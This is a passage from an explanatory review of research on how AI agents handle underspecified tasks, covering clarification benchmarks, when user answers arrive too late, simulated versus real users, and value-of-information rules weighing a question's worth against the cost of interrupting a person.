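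Across all three benchmarks, the vaguest questions cut scores by 26% to 65%. Agents asked for clarification in at most 18% of runs, and in 48% to 93% they carried on with no sign of noticing that something was missing. Removing only the scope or only the technical terms also usually lowered scores, but removing only the preferences did less harm.

The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. Someone checking the sources could therefore find nothing wrong with a report about the wrong illness. The only reliable check is to compare the report with what the user wanted, which the agent didn't know in this experiment.

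Stating an assumption didn't solve the problem either. In three of the four conditions, reports that stated one lost more quality than reports by agents that noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large. A stated assumption can still save the reader time, because a doctor who meant something else can see from "I have assumed you mean bleeding in the lungs" that the report is no use.

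Some of the fall in scores comes from the experiment's design, since no agent could reliably recover a detail that the rewriting had removed. The scoring may also penalise clarifying questions, because they contain none of the material the judge checks for. Two of the agents run on small models, and the third is older than the best models now available. How seldom the agents asked is more informative than the fall in scores, although their instructions did not warn them that questions might be incomplete. Software benchmarks such as Ambig-SWE can test the code an agent writes from a vague request, but no such test exists for a long research report.

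### Success on open-ended tasks at Anthropic

The best evidence that agents are catching up on loosely specified work comes from Anthropic, which sorts its staff's Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty. The top level consists of open-ended problems that nobody has clearly specified and whose solution the engineer can't yet picture. Claude's success rate on those problems rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

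In the essay's example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers, with little other instruction. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days a person would normally have needed.

That is impressive autonomy, but the engineer left only the method unspecified. It was clear that the jobs should stop crashing, and Claude could test whether they had. Anthropic likewise writes that humans supply the goal but "no longer need to supply the method", and that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. The sales report leaves part of the goal unspecified. An agent could easily write the program, but no test would reveal how the manager wants to treat refunds.

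The 76% also depends on how Anthropic counts success. Another Claude model grades each session on whether the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections, so flaws that the user discovers after the session aren't counted. The mix of tasks also changes over time, and users may have learned which open-ended problems were worth giving to Claude. These effects could account for some of the 50 points, but probably not most of them, since staff also corrected or took over from Claude less often as the year went on.

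Another test in the essay comes closer to measuring judgement about direction. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest the next step. A Claude judge that knew how the session ended preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. This comparison favours the models because Anthropic selected moments where the researcher had chosen poorly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

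In a larger project, agents worked on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of it. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always had a score to improve.

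### What experienced users supply

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how users and Claude divide decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Users therefore still supply most of the goal, but these figures don't show that they had to, since some may have been happy to leave some of those choices to Claude.

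Agents did more on their own when users had more expertise. In a typical session with a novice, each instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words with an expert. Because experts also do different work, Anthropic compared similar sessions and found that each step up its five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions per instruction. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that comes to about 41% more actions, much less than the raw difference.

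An expert here is someone who knows the subject of the task. Anthropic's example is an accountant who has never programmed in Python but who tells Claude exactly which rules a program must enforce and notices the unusual case it gets wrong. After similar adjustments, 15% of novice sessions ended in verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. For users at the intermediate level or above, the rate was 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Professional programming experience mattered less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and people in other jobs in about 26%.

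These results fit the idea that a clear goal lets an agent do more, but they can't prove it. The model rated expertise partly by how precisely the user gave directions, so people who specify tasks well would score as experts almost by definition. It also considered whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could look like a novice's. Experts also contribute more than a precise first instruction, because they can recognise a wrong result.

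Even so, most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, and mastery added little. A manager who knows how the shop handles refunds may therefore get most of the benefit without knowing anything about databases.

### When the task is hard and when it is unstated

A task is hard when the agent knows what the person wants but may be unable to produce it. The Navier–Stokes problem, for example, was extremely hard but completely stated. A task is unstated when the agent could produce the result but doesn't know which result the person wants. An agent can easily set the time zone for a sales report once the manager has said which one to use.

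Progress on the first kind of difficulty doesn't remove the second. Let $u$ be the probability that the agent's interpretation matches what the person wants, and $c$ the probability that it carries out that interpretation well. A result is usable with probability $u \times c$. Suppose the manager hasn't specified the time zone, how to treat refunds or whether to count unpaid orders, and the agent has an independent 70% chance of guessing each correctly. Then $u$ is $0.7^3$, or about 34%. If a better model raises $c$ from 50% to 95%, the share of usable reports rises from 17% to 33%, and even perfect execution would raise it only to 34%.

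Better models can also raise $u$. If the new model finds the time zone in last quarter's report, only two guesses remain and the share of usable reports rises to 47%. The improvement on freelance briefs suggests that models have also learned more of the standards that professionals take for granted. But a more capable model has no obvious advantage in guessing a refund rule that only the manager knows, and even less of one if the manager hasn't decided on the rule.

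How much of the gain carries over to underspecified tasks therefore depends on what the instructions leave out. If they omit only the method, most of the gain seems to carry over, as Anthropic's open-ended tasks suggest. If they omit standards that the agent can look up or that most professionals share, a good part of the gain carries over, though a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is still well short of reliable. If they omit private or undecided details, none of these studies gives good reason to expect much of the gain to carry over. None of them tested successive models on the same tasks with and without such details, so the size of the difference is still unknown.

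Longer tasks could make private details more important, because a week of work involves more choices than an hour. If a week-long project depends on ten details that the agent has to guess, and it guesses each one correctly 90% of the time, it will get all ten right in only about 35% of projects, however well it does the rest of the work.

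## What does an answer from the user add, and when does it come too late?

An agent that lacks private details can avoid guessing them if it asks and somebody replies. Researchers have tested how much the replies help by running agents on the same incomplete tasks with and without someone to ask. Most of these experiments use software tasks, and in most of them another AI model plays the user.

### Vague bug reports with someone to ask

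*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started from SWE-bench Verified, 500 real problem reports ("issues") from Python projects that human reviewers had judged complete enough to solve. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary that gave the general problem but left out the details needed to fix it. Agents worked from the complete issue, the summary alone, or the summary with a simulated user they could question. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the complete issue, the developers' discussion of it and a list of the files that needed changes. It replied "I don't have that information" when asked about anything this material didn't cover.

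All six models fixed significantly more issues when they could ask. The largest relative gain over working from the summary alone was 74%, which would take a model from 20 issues fixed out of 100 to about 35. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on complete issues, compared with up to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, 59% for Deepseek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. The sixth model was Qwen 3 Coder.

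A user's answers would probably help less with an ordinary vague issue. Real issues contain more code snippets, error messages and file references than GPT-4o's summaries did. The instructions also told the agents that details were missing and required them to ask. Some of the answers also contained more than a typical user knows. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 60% of the issues where it learned which files to change, but 38% of the others.

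Newer models still benefit a great deal from a user's answers. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. Agents could ask a simulated client unlimited questions before writing any code, and then had to finish alone. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking, 49% after asking and 75% when it had all the requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine, completing 67% after asking.

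Asking therefore closed between half and two thirds of the gap for the two models tested all three ways. The agents usually stopped asking too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, they had obtained full details of only 34% to 54% of the requirements hidden from them, depending on the model. They also sometimes misunderstood the replies, and answered incorrectly on 3% to 6% of the requirements the client had fully explained.

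### Noticing that something is missing

In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either a complete issue or a summary, and let it decide whether to ask questions. When told neutrally to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about 56% of the summaries and 8% of the complete issues. When the instruction stressed that success depended on asking, it asked about 82% and 3%, making the right choice 89% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached 84% at best, and no other model passed 70%. Under the stronger instructions, Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything, including more than 90% of the complete issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. The test counted only questions in an agent's first three steps.

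Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, found the same weakness in models from early 2026. Each of their 300 tasks has three to five gaps that an agent can't fill by searching or guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks with complete information, but only 39% when it had to work out what to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. On software tasks, both models fell from just under 70% to below 10%. A single unfilled gap fails the whole task, which is strict scoring, but the agents had someone to ask and mostly failed to use them.

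The wording of a request can make a missing detail harder to notice. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail may make the gap easier to notice. A manager who writes "use the usual time zone" could therefore get a worse report than one who doesn't mention time zones.

### Which questions help

An agent that notices missing information can still waste the user's time with a poor question. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing details matter most and which questions a user can answer. They used expert reviewers' comments on 112 badly underspecified issues to sort the missing information into six kinds. GPT-5 then removed one to three of these kinds from complete issues, and an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% across 700 cases.

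The researchers used Shapley values to estimate how much each kind of information contributes to the result, comparing combinations in which it is present or missing. Information about the error itself, such as an error message or a record of where the program crashed, scored highest at 0.183. Guidance on how to implement the fix scored 0.098, and a description of the expected behaviour scored 0.057. The margins of error overlap, so the order is only suggestive. The paper also argues that users most often omit details that matter less, but this conclusion is unreliable because the paper's text and table give conflicting figures for how often the top-scoring kind is missing.

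This ranking applies to fixing bugs and doesn't carry over directly to a sales report, which has no crash to describe. The findings on answerable questions carry over more easily. GPT-5 judged a question answerable if the complete issue contained the answer and the vague version did not. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see, copy or do, such as "Which Python version?" Unanswerable ones asked how the program worked internally or called for a judgement, such as "What is the optimal version?" The shop manager can say which time zone the finance team uses, but probably not how the database should store timestamps.

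The researchers then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask relevant and answerable questions. They compared it with larger models on 250 issues, with the same agent writing the code each time.

| Source of the questions | Questions per issue | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Complete issue supplied | 0 | 41.6% |

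CLARITI solved only three more issues than GPT-5, but it asked 41% fewer questions. When trained without the reward for answerable questions, it had a success rate of 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that useless exchanges clutter the text the agent works from.

More questions stopped helping for a similar reason. As the number of questions rose, the success rate levelled off and the share of questions the user could answer fell. The levelling off alone doesn't prove that the extra questions were useless, because harder issues may also prompt more questions. But a user has only so many relevant details to give, and once the agent has them, each further question takes up the user's attention and adds little.

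### The same answer at different points in the run

A good question can come after the agent has done most of the work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using 84 underspecified tasks from Pu and colleagues' collection. They first counted how many actions an agent needed with complete instructions. Then they ran it on the incomplete version and inserted the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number, in a message that read like a user's afterthought. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measured how much a correct answer helps at each point, whether or not an agent would have asked for it.

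The tasks lacked four kinds of information. A goal is missing if the agent doesn't know what to produce, for instance whether the manager wants one daily total or a list of every order. An input is missing if the agent doesn't know which data to use, for instance which of two order databases. The other kinds are constraints, such as a rule for excluding test orders, and context, such as who "the team" is.

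Gulati and colleagues expected the kinds to differ because the agent's early actions depend on them to different degrees. If $C_d(t)$ is the share of the actions up to time $t$ that depend on missing detail $d$, and the agent can't undo those actions, then the value $V_d(t)$ of learning the detail at that time is limited by

$$V_d(t) \le V_d(0)\,(1-C_d(t)).$$

$C_d$ rises quickly when an agent misunderstands the goal, because it builds the wrong thing from its first step, and more slowly when the agent lacks one data source, because it can do other work first.

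The table covers two of the three task sets and shows how often at least one of three attempts at a task succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code.

| Missing detail | Known from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
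| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

According to the paper's abstract, answers about the goal lose nearly all their value after 10% of the run, answers about inputs keep value until about 50%, and any answer after the midpoint does worse than never asking. The results for goals on MCP-Atlas come close to the first claim. An answer at 10% restored almost the full benefit, but by 30% three quarters of it was gone. However, these results come from only 18 combinations of task and model, and the drop between 10% and 30% amounts to five of them.

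The evidence for the other two claims is weaker. On MCP-Atlas, an answer about inputs at the midpoint raised the success rate by only three points, out of a possible 24. On SWE-Bench Pro, answers about inputs kept most of their value at the midpoint, but so did answers about the goal. Late answers on SWE-Bench Pro never did worse than no answer, and learning the goal even 90% of the way through the run raised success from 46% to 71%. The clearest case of harm is on MCP-Atlas, where success was eight points lower with a very late answer about inputs than with no answer, a difference of about two cases out of 28.

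The two sets may differ because code is easy to change. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo its actions, but a coding agent that learns the goal late can often rewrite a function and keep much of what it found out about the project. Late answers still led to wasted work. On SWE-Bench Pro, the number of unnecessary actions before the answer rose from 0.7 to 10.4 when the answer came at 90% instead of 10%.

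On the third set, simulated office work from TheAgentCompany, agents so rarely succeeded even with complete instructions that timing made no clear difference. The evidence as a whole supports asking early, especially about the goal, but it doesn't establish a deadline that applies to every task. Most MCP-Atlas runs would have taken fewer than 20 actions, so 10% of a run often meant the first action, and nobody has yet shown that an agent working for ten hours can wait an hour to learn its goal.

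Gulati and colleagues also recorded when agents asked questions unprompted in 300 sessions on the office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that no model asked within the best window. The averages do fall far past the 10% mark for goals, but GPT-5.2's average is within the 50% window they propose for inputs. GPT-5.2 also asked more often than Claude but succeeded in fewer sessions, 3% compared with 11%.

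### Being available at the start

If early answers are the most useful, the same amount of attention helps more at the start of a run than spread evenly through it. Suppose the sales report takes four hours, the agent asks at the start what the report is for, and the answer is useful only in the first 24 minutes (10% of the run). The manager has one hour to spare. If they split it into ten-minute periods scattered at random through the four hours, they are available a quarter of the time and have a 44% chance ($1 - 0.75^2$) of seeing the question within 20 minutes. If they stay at their desk for the first hour, they will almost certainly see it in time.

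Timing here means how much of the work is done, not how many hours have passed. If an agent stops and waits overnight, it still gets its answer early in the run, so the manager loses time but no work is wasted. If it guesses and continues, the answer may arrive after the report is finished. A manager who is available at the start avoids both problems. But a manager who starts six agents at once may face six sets of important questions within a few minutes, so it could be better to start them one after another.

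The manager can't always answer every question before the agent begins. An agent may have to open the order records before it discovers that some orders have two dates. Trinh and colleagues designed their tasks so that many gaps would appear only during the work. When they kept Claude Opus 4.6 from looking at the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

Li and colleagues tested whether agents should be able to keep asking questions while they write code. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of projects when it had to finish its questions before coding and 26% when it could ask questions while coding. GLM-5.3 Flash fell from 39% to 13%. The researchers suspect that agents confused new answers with their own earlier assumptions. This result is compatible with the one from Trinh and colleagues, because agents that had to ask first could still inspect the files before asking. Both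 results fit a routine in which the agent spends a few minutes inspecting the files, then asks its questions together before it starts coding.

Real clients also reveal much of what they want early. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. Clients may not have decided on some of the others until later. A manager who decides how to treat refunds only after seeing a draft, for example, also needs to be available at that point.

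### Simulated users and real ones

The main weakness of this evidence is that almost all of the users were simulated. A simulated user answers at once, has the full requirements and doesn't get tired of questions. The experiments therefore measure the value of immediate, correct answers, which a busy manager can't always give. In SWE-Clar, a second AI model checked the simulated client's replies and sent back 561 of 4,418 for revision. Nearly half of those were wrong at first and had been corrected by the time the agent saw them.

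*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users were more cooperative and gave more information at once. When GPT-4o played the user, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The real gap could be larger, because the participants were acting out written instructions and so already knew what they were supposed to want. The researchers caution that their results may not apply to coding.

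Simulated users can make an agent look worse than it is as well as better. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every result wouldn't correct the error. Some simulated users are also less helpful than a person would be. The one in HiL-Bench replies "irrelevant question" unless the agent asks about a registered gap, whereas a colleague might guess what the agent needs and volunteer it.

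*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with three types of simulated user, some deliberately difficult, modelled on real conversations between developers and coding agents. When the user was a precise expert, 45% of the agents' questions brought out at least one new requirement, compared with 18% when the user spoke vaguely and 21% when the user kept changing their mind. GPT-5.6 Sol typically stopped after two or three rounds with the expert but went on for 14 or 15 with the vague user, so it asked the most questions of the user whose answers were least likely to reveal a new requirement. The user who changed their mind often revealed new requirements only after several rounds, when an agent that asks all its questions at the start would already be working.

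*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* comes closer to a distracted person.

The simulated user in that 2026 paper brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." An agent that considered how valuable an answer was likely to be before asking still gave more correct results than agents using other methods, as long as it could decide when to stop asking. But this was a question-answering test with two older Llama models, and every reply came immediately, even the dismissive ones.

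Simulated users also don't show how answering questions affects what people do afterwards. In an experiment with real participants, *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people who had answered clarifying questions spent less time reviewing the AI's response, whether it was right or wrong, than people who hadn't been asked anything, who spent an average of 81 seconds. A shorter review is a benefit if the answers have made the response more reliable. But those who had answered questions spent about as long on responses that broke their requirements as on those that followed them. A manager who has settled the time zone at the start may therefore be less likely to notice that the report counts refunds on the wrong day.

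## When is a question worth the interruption?

A question may not be worth asking even if the answer would improve the result, because a real manager has to stop doing something else to answer it.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

A standard way to make this comparison dates from 1999, when the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described a program called LookOut. It read incoming email and estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz gave each possible outcome a utility, a score from 0 to 1, and had the program choose the option with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of acting, for example, is

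$$p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted}).$$

Suppose LookOut scores 1 for making an appointment the user wants, or for leaving the user alone when they don't want one. It scores 0 for making an unwanted appointment and 0.2 for failing to make a wanted one. Asking scores 0.8 whether or not the user wants the appointment, because the question takes a moment to answer. If $p$ is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the expected score is $p$ for acting, 0.8 for asking and $1 - 0.8p$ for doing nothing. LookOut should therefore do nothing if $p$ is below 25%, ask if it is between 25% and 80%, and act if it is above 80%.

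These thresholds depend on what the user is doing. If the user is busy and a question scores only 0.6, asking is best only when the probability is between 50% and 60%. If the question scores less than about 0.56, asking is never best. Horvitz also noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more certain before it acts. LookOut waited longer to make an offer after a long message, because users wanted time to read it.

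An agent building a sales report has fewer options. The manager has already requested the work, so doing nothing rarely makes sense. The agent must either ask or go ahead with the most likely reading of the request.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better the expected result becomes if the agent decides after learning an answer. The idea comes from decision theory in the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. Let $b$ be the agent's beliefs about what the person wants, and $V(b)$ the expected value of the best action given those beliefs. If answer $y$ to question $q$ would change the beliefs to $b_y$, then

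$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b).$$

The agent should ask if this value is greater than $c$, the cost of asking.

The rule becomes simpler when one assumption is in doubt. Let $e$ be the probability that the assumption is wrong and $L$ the loss if it is. Going ahead has an expected loss of $eL$, and a correct answer removes that loss, so the answer is worth $eL$. The agent should ask when

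$$eL > c, \quad\text{or}\quad e > \frac{c}{L}.$$

Suppose using the wrong time zone would waste 60 minutes of the manager's time and answering a question takes 5. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 5/60, or about 8%. If waiting for the reply is as bad as losing another 6 minutes, the threshold rises to 11/60, or about 18%. An agent that is 90% sure of the time zone should therefore ask in the first case and go ahead in the second.

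Wang and colleagues divide these burdens further in their model, with separate penalties for the notification, the answer and each period of delay. An agent that still has other work to do loses little by waiting, so it may have reason to ask sooner. If it finds the answer in the records before the manager replies, it can withdraw the question, and the manager will only have had to see a notification.

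The agent can also be very uncertain and still have no reason to ask. If every order arrived at an hour when Los Angeles and London had the same date, both time zones would produce the same report, so the manager's answer would not affect it. A method that asks whatever reduces uncertainty most would not take this into account. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* compared its method with two uncertainty-based methods in a question-answering test with GPT-5.4-mini. The uncertainty-based methods were about as accurate but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

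### Drafts, deletions and stated assumptions

The same question can be worth asking for one task but not another. The table holds the manager's time fixed at 5 minutes and varies the other factors.

| Situation | Loss if wrong | Cost of asking | Ask if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished report | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 8% |
| Finished report, with a costly wait | 60 minutes | 11 minutes | 18% |
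| Draft that the manager will correct | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 50% |
| Deleting order records without a backup | 50 hours | 5 minutes | 0.17% |

In the last row, an agent that is 99% sure which records are test orders should still ask. No agent can reliably distinguish a 0.1% chance of error from a 0.3% chance, so a company would do better to require approval for every such deletion than to rely on the agent's estimate.

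If an agent submits a draft instead of asking a question, the manager's correction gives it the same information as an answer would, and the manager has to correct the draft only if the agent guessed wrong. *Rational Clarification* includes the possibility of later correction when calculating whether to ask. When simulated users could correct an answer afterwards, its method asked fewer questions and needed less input overall, while the other methods asked more questions than before.

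That saving depends on the manager noticing the mistake. Suppose the manager catches half of the wrong time zones in a draft and loses 10 minutes on each, but loses 60 minutes later on each one missed. The average loss per mistake is then 35 minutes, and the threshold for asking falls from 50% to 14%.

The agent can make mistakes easier to catch by stating its assumption, for instance by writing "Days follow London time" at the top of the report. Suppose this line takes a minute to read and raises the share of mistakes the manager catches from 50% to 90%. The average loss from a wrong assumption then falls to 15 minutes. If the chance of error is $e$, the expected loss in minutes is $35e$ for going ahead silently, $1 + 15e$ for stating the assumption, and 5 for asking. It is best to say nothing if $e$ is below 5%, to state the assumption if it is between 5% and about 27%, and to ask if it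 is higher.

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, tested a more elaborate way of showing assumptions. Their program, Sidecar, sits next to the agent's chat and lists decisions the agent makes as it works. In a study with 16 people, it helped participants notice things they had not specified and would otherwise have found only in the finished result. It also increased the mental effort they reported, partly because they had to work out how its suggestions related to the agent's work. Because reading stated assumptions takes effort, a report that lists thirty of them may be worse than one short question.

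The agent could also produce two drafts, one for each time zone, and let the manager choose. This takes more computing, but the agent doesn't have to wait, and it also works for details the manager hasn't decided yet. If comparing the drafts takes four minutes, it takes slightly less of the manager's time than answering the question. But three details with two options each would need eight drafts, and the right version may not be among them.

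Sometimes the agent can avoid the choice by doing less. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. An agent could similarly give the manager hourly sales totals, which add up to daily totals in either time zone.

### What does an interruption cost?

The 5 minutes in these examples is an assumption. The time a question takes includes reading it, thinking of an answer and getting back to the interrupted work, and estimates of that last part differ between studies.

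In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, mostly German university students, played a personnel manager answering email. Each answered three sets of 12 messages. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or sent an instant message about every two minutes, with questions about either personnel matters or something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party. Participants had to respond at once.

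People took 22.8 minutes without interruptions, 20.3 with related ones and 20.6 with unrelated ones, excluding the time spent on the interruptions. They made no more errors when interrupted, although they wrote somewhat shorter messages. But their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration and effort. Mark and colleagues suggest that people worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose. If so, measuring only time understates the burden of a question, especially over a whole day, which this experiment didn't test. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (a 2010 working paper) instead found longer task times but no effect on stress.

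Programming probably requires people to hold more in mind than answering simple emails from a fact sheet. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded work sessions from 85 programmers. They counted a new session after any break of 15 minutes or more and measured how long the programmer took to start editing code. Among sessions with any editing, the first edit came within a minute in only 10% and after more than half an hour in about 30%. Programmers usually looked through other parts of the code first.

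These times don't directly measure recovery. The recordings don't show why a session stopped, so a break could have been a meeting, lunch or an online search for example code. A programmer who reads code for half an hour before changing it may also be doing useful work, and the study has no uninterrupted sessions for comparison. Parnin and Rugaber cite earlier research at several software companies, where developers typically needed 15 minutes to recover from an interruption. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites estimates of 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for work on software architecture or security.

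Differences this large affect whether an agent should ask. If a question takes 15 minutes in total and a mistake would waste 60, the agent should ask only when the chance of a mistake is above 25%. If the question takes 45 minutes, the threshold rises to 75%, and if it takes more than an hour, no question about this report is worth asking.

None of these studies looked at people supervising agents. An agent can leave its question in a list until the person reaches a pause, whereas Mark's participants had to answer immediately. The person may also already be waiting for the agent, in which case a question interrupts very little. But in interviews with 12 people who use agents daily, Pu, Cai and colleagues found that 11 had switched to other work while an agent ran. Several described getting absorbed in something else for longer than they intended. For them, an agent's question is much like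 any other interruption, and the Mark experiment suggests that it won't be less disruptive just because it is about a related subject.

The best estimate therefore depends on when the question arrives. A manager who has just sat down to check the agent's progress might lose two minutes, which puts the threshold at about 3%. If the same question arrives while the manager is preparing the company's accounts, the manager might lose 20 minutes, which raises the threshold to 33%. An agent that can see the manager's calendar could use it to estimate the difference, though a calendar doesn't show how hard someone is concentrating.

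### Language-model agents that apply the rule

Dong and colleagues had a model list the things a user might want, give each a probability, and predict how the user would answer each possible question. The agent then asked the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and stopped when no question was worth asking. They tested this on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights and shopping online. A correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so the agent had reason to ask more before diagnosing.

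The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition. It did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on the combined animal and disease task, in points after subtracting the penalty for questions.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
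|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the agent would have done better never to ask anything. It presumably overestimated how much its questions would help, because an accurate estimate would have led it to stop asking. This matters for busy managers, because an agent most needs to judge its questions well when interrupting is most disruptive.

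In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) calculate the value of a question from the fields of the tool the agent wants to use. If a user says "call Alex from work" and the address book has two people named Alex, the agent starts with two possible calls. If only one Alex has a work number, the agent can make the call without asking. If both do, each call has a 50% chance of being right, and the user's answer would raise that to 100%. The method also adds a penalty for asking about the same field again.

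On ambiguous requests, GPT-4o with this method asked an average of 1.39 questions per task, compared with 2.07 to 3.42 for four other methods. It got 60% of the tool calls right, compared with 43% to 56% for the others. It still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request was complete. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, so a wrong file name counts as much as a wrong share purchase. An agent with real responsibilities would need to account for how much harm each mistake could do.

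*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from testing an adapted version of Dong's method with eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks. Compared with letting agents ask freely, the adapted method lowered the average task score from 49.4 to 47.4 and slightly raised the demand on users' attention, from 29.5 to 30.7 on a 100-point scale. It weighed the burden of a question against how much the agent expected to learn about the user's needs, rather than against the loss from a wrong action. The study is therefore not a full test of the rule, but it shows that a rough approximation can fail to save attention.

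### When the agent's estimate is wrong

The rule depends on the agent estimating $e$ accurately. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a wrong time zone at 5% when it is actually 20%. It goes ahead because 5% is below the 8% threshold, and the manager loses an average of 12 minutes to save 5. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. Giving a model more time to reason may not help. In the *Rational Clarification* experiments, ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased, and seemed to spend the extra effort on writing a better answer.

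An agent makes a bigger error when it never considers the other reading. It then treats $e$ as zero, so no question can seem worth asking. Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) created this situation with 51 data-science tasks in *Ambig-DS*. In one, the agent originally had to predict a column called "count", the number of bicycles rented. The researchers renamed the column "val_1", added an equally plausible "val_2", and asked the agent to predict "value". Five agents chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of tasks, about as often as if they had guessed at random, and never mentioned the ambiguity. They had no one to ask in this test, but they could have stated their assumption.

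When the researchers let the agents ask one question and answered it truthfully, the agents recovered much of the lost performance. But no wording of the instructions made them ask at the right times. They asked about fully specified tasks when encouraged to ask questions, and silently guessed on ambiguous tasks when discouraged from asking.

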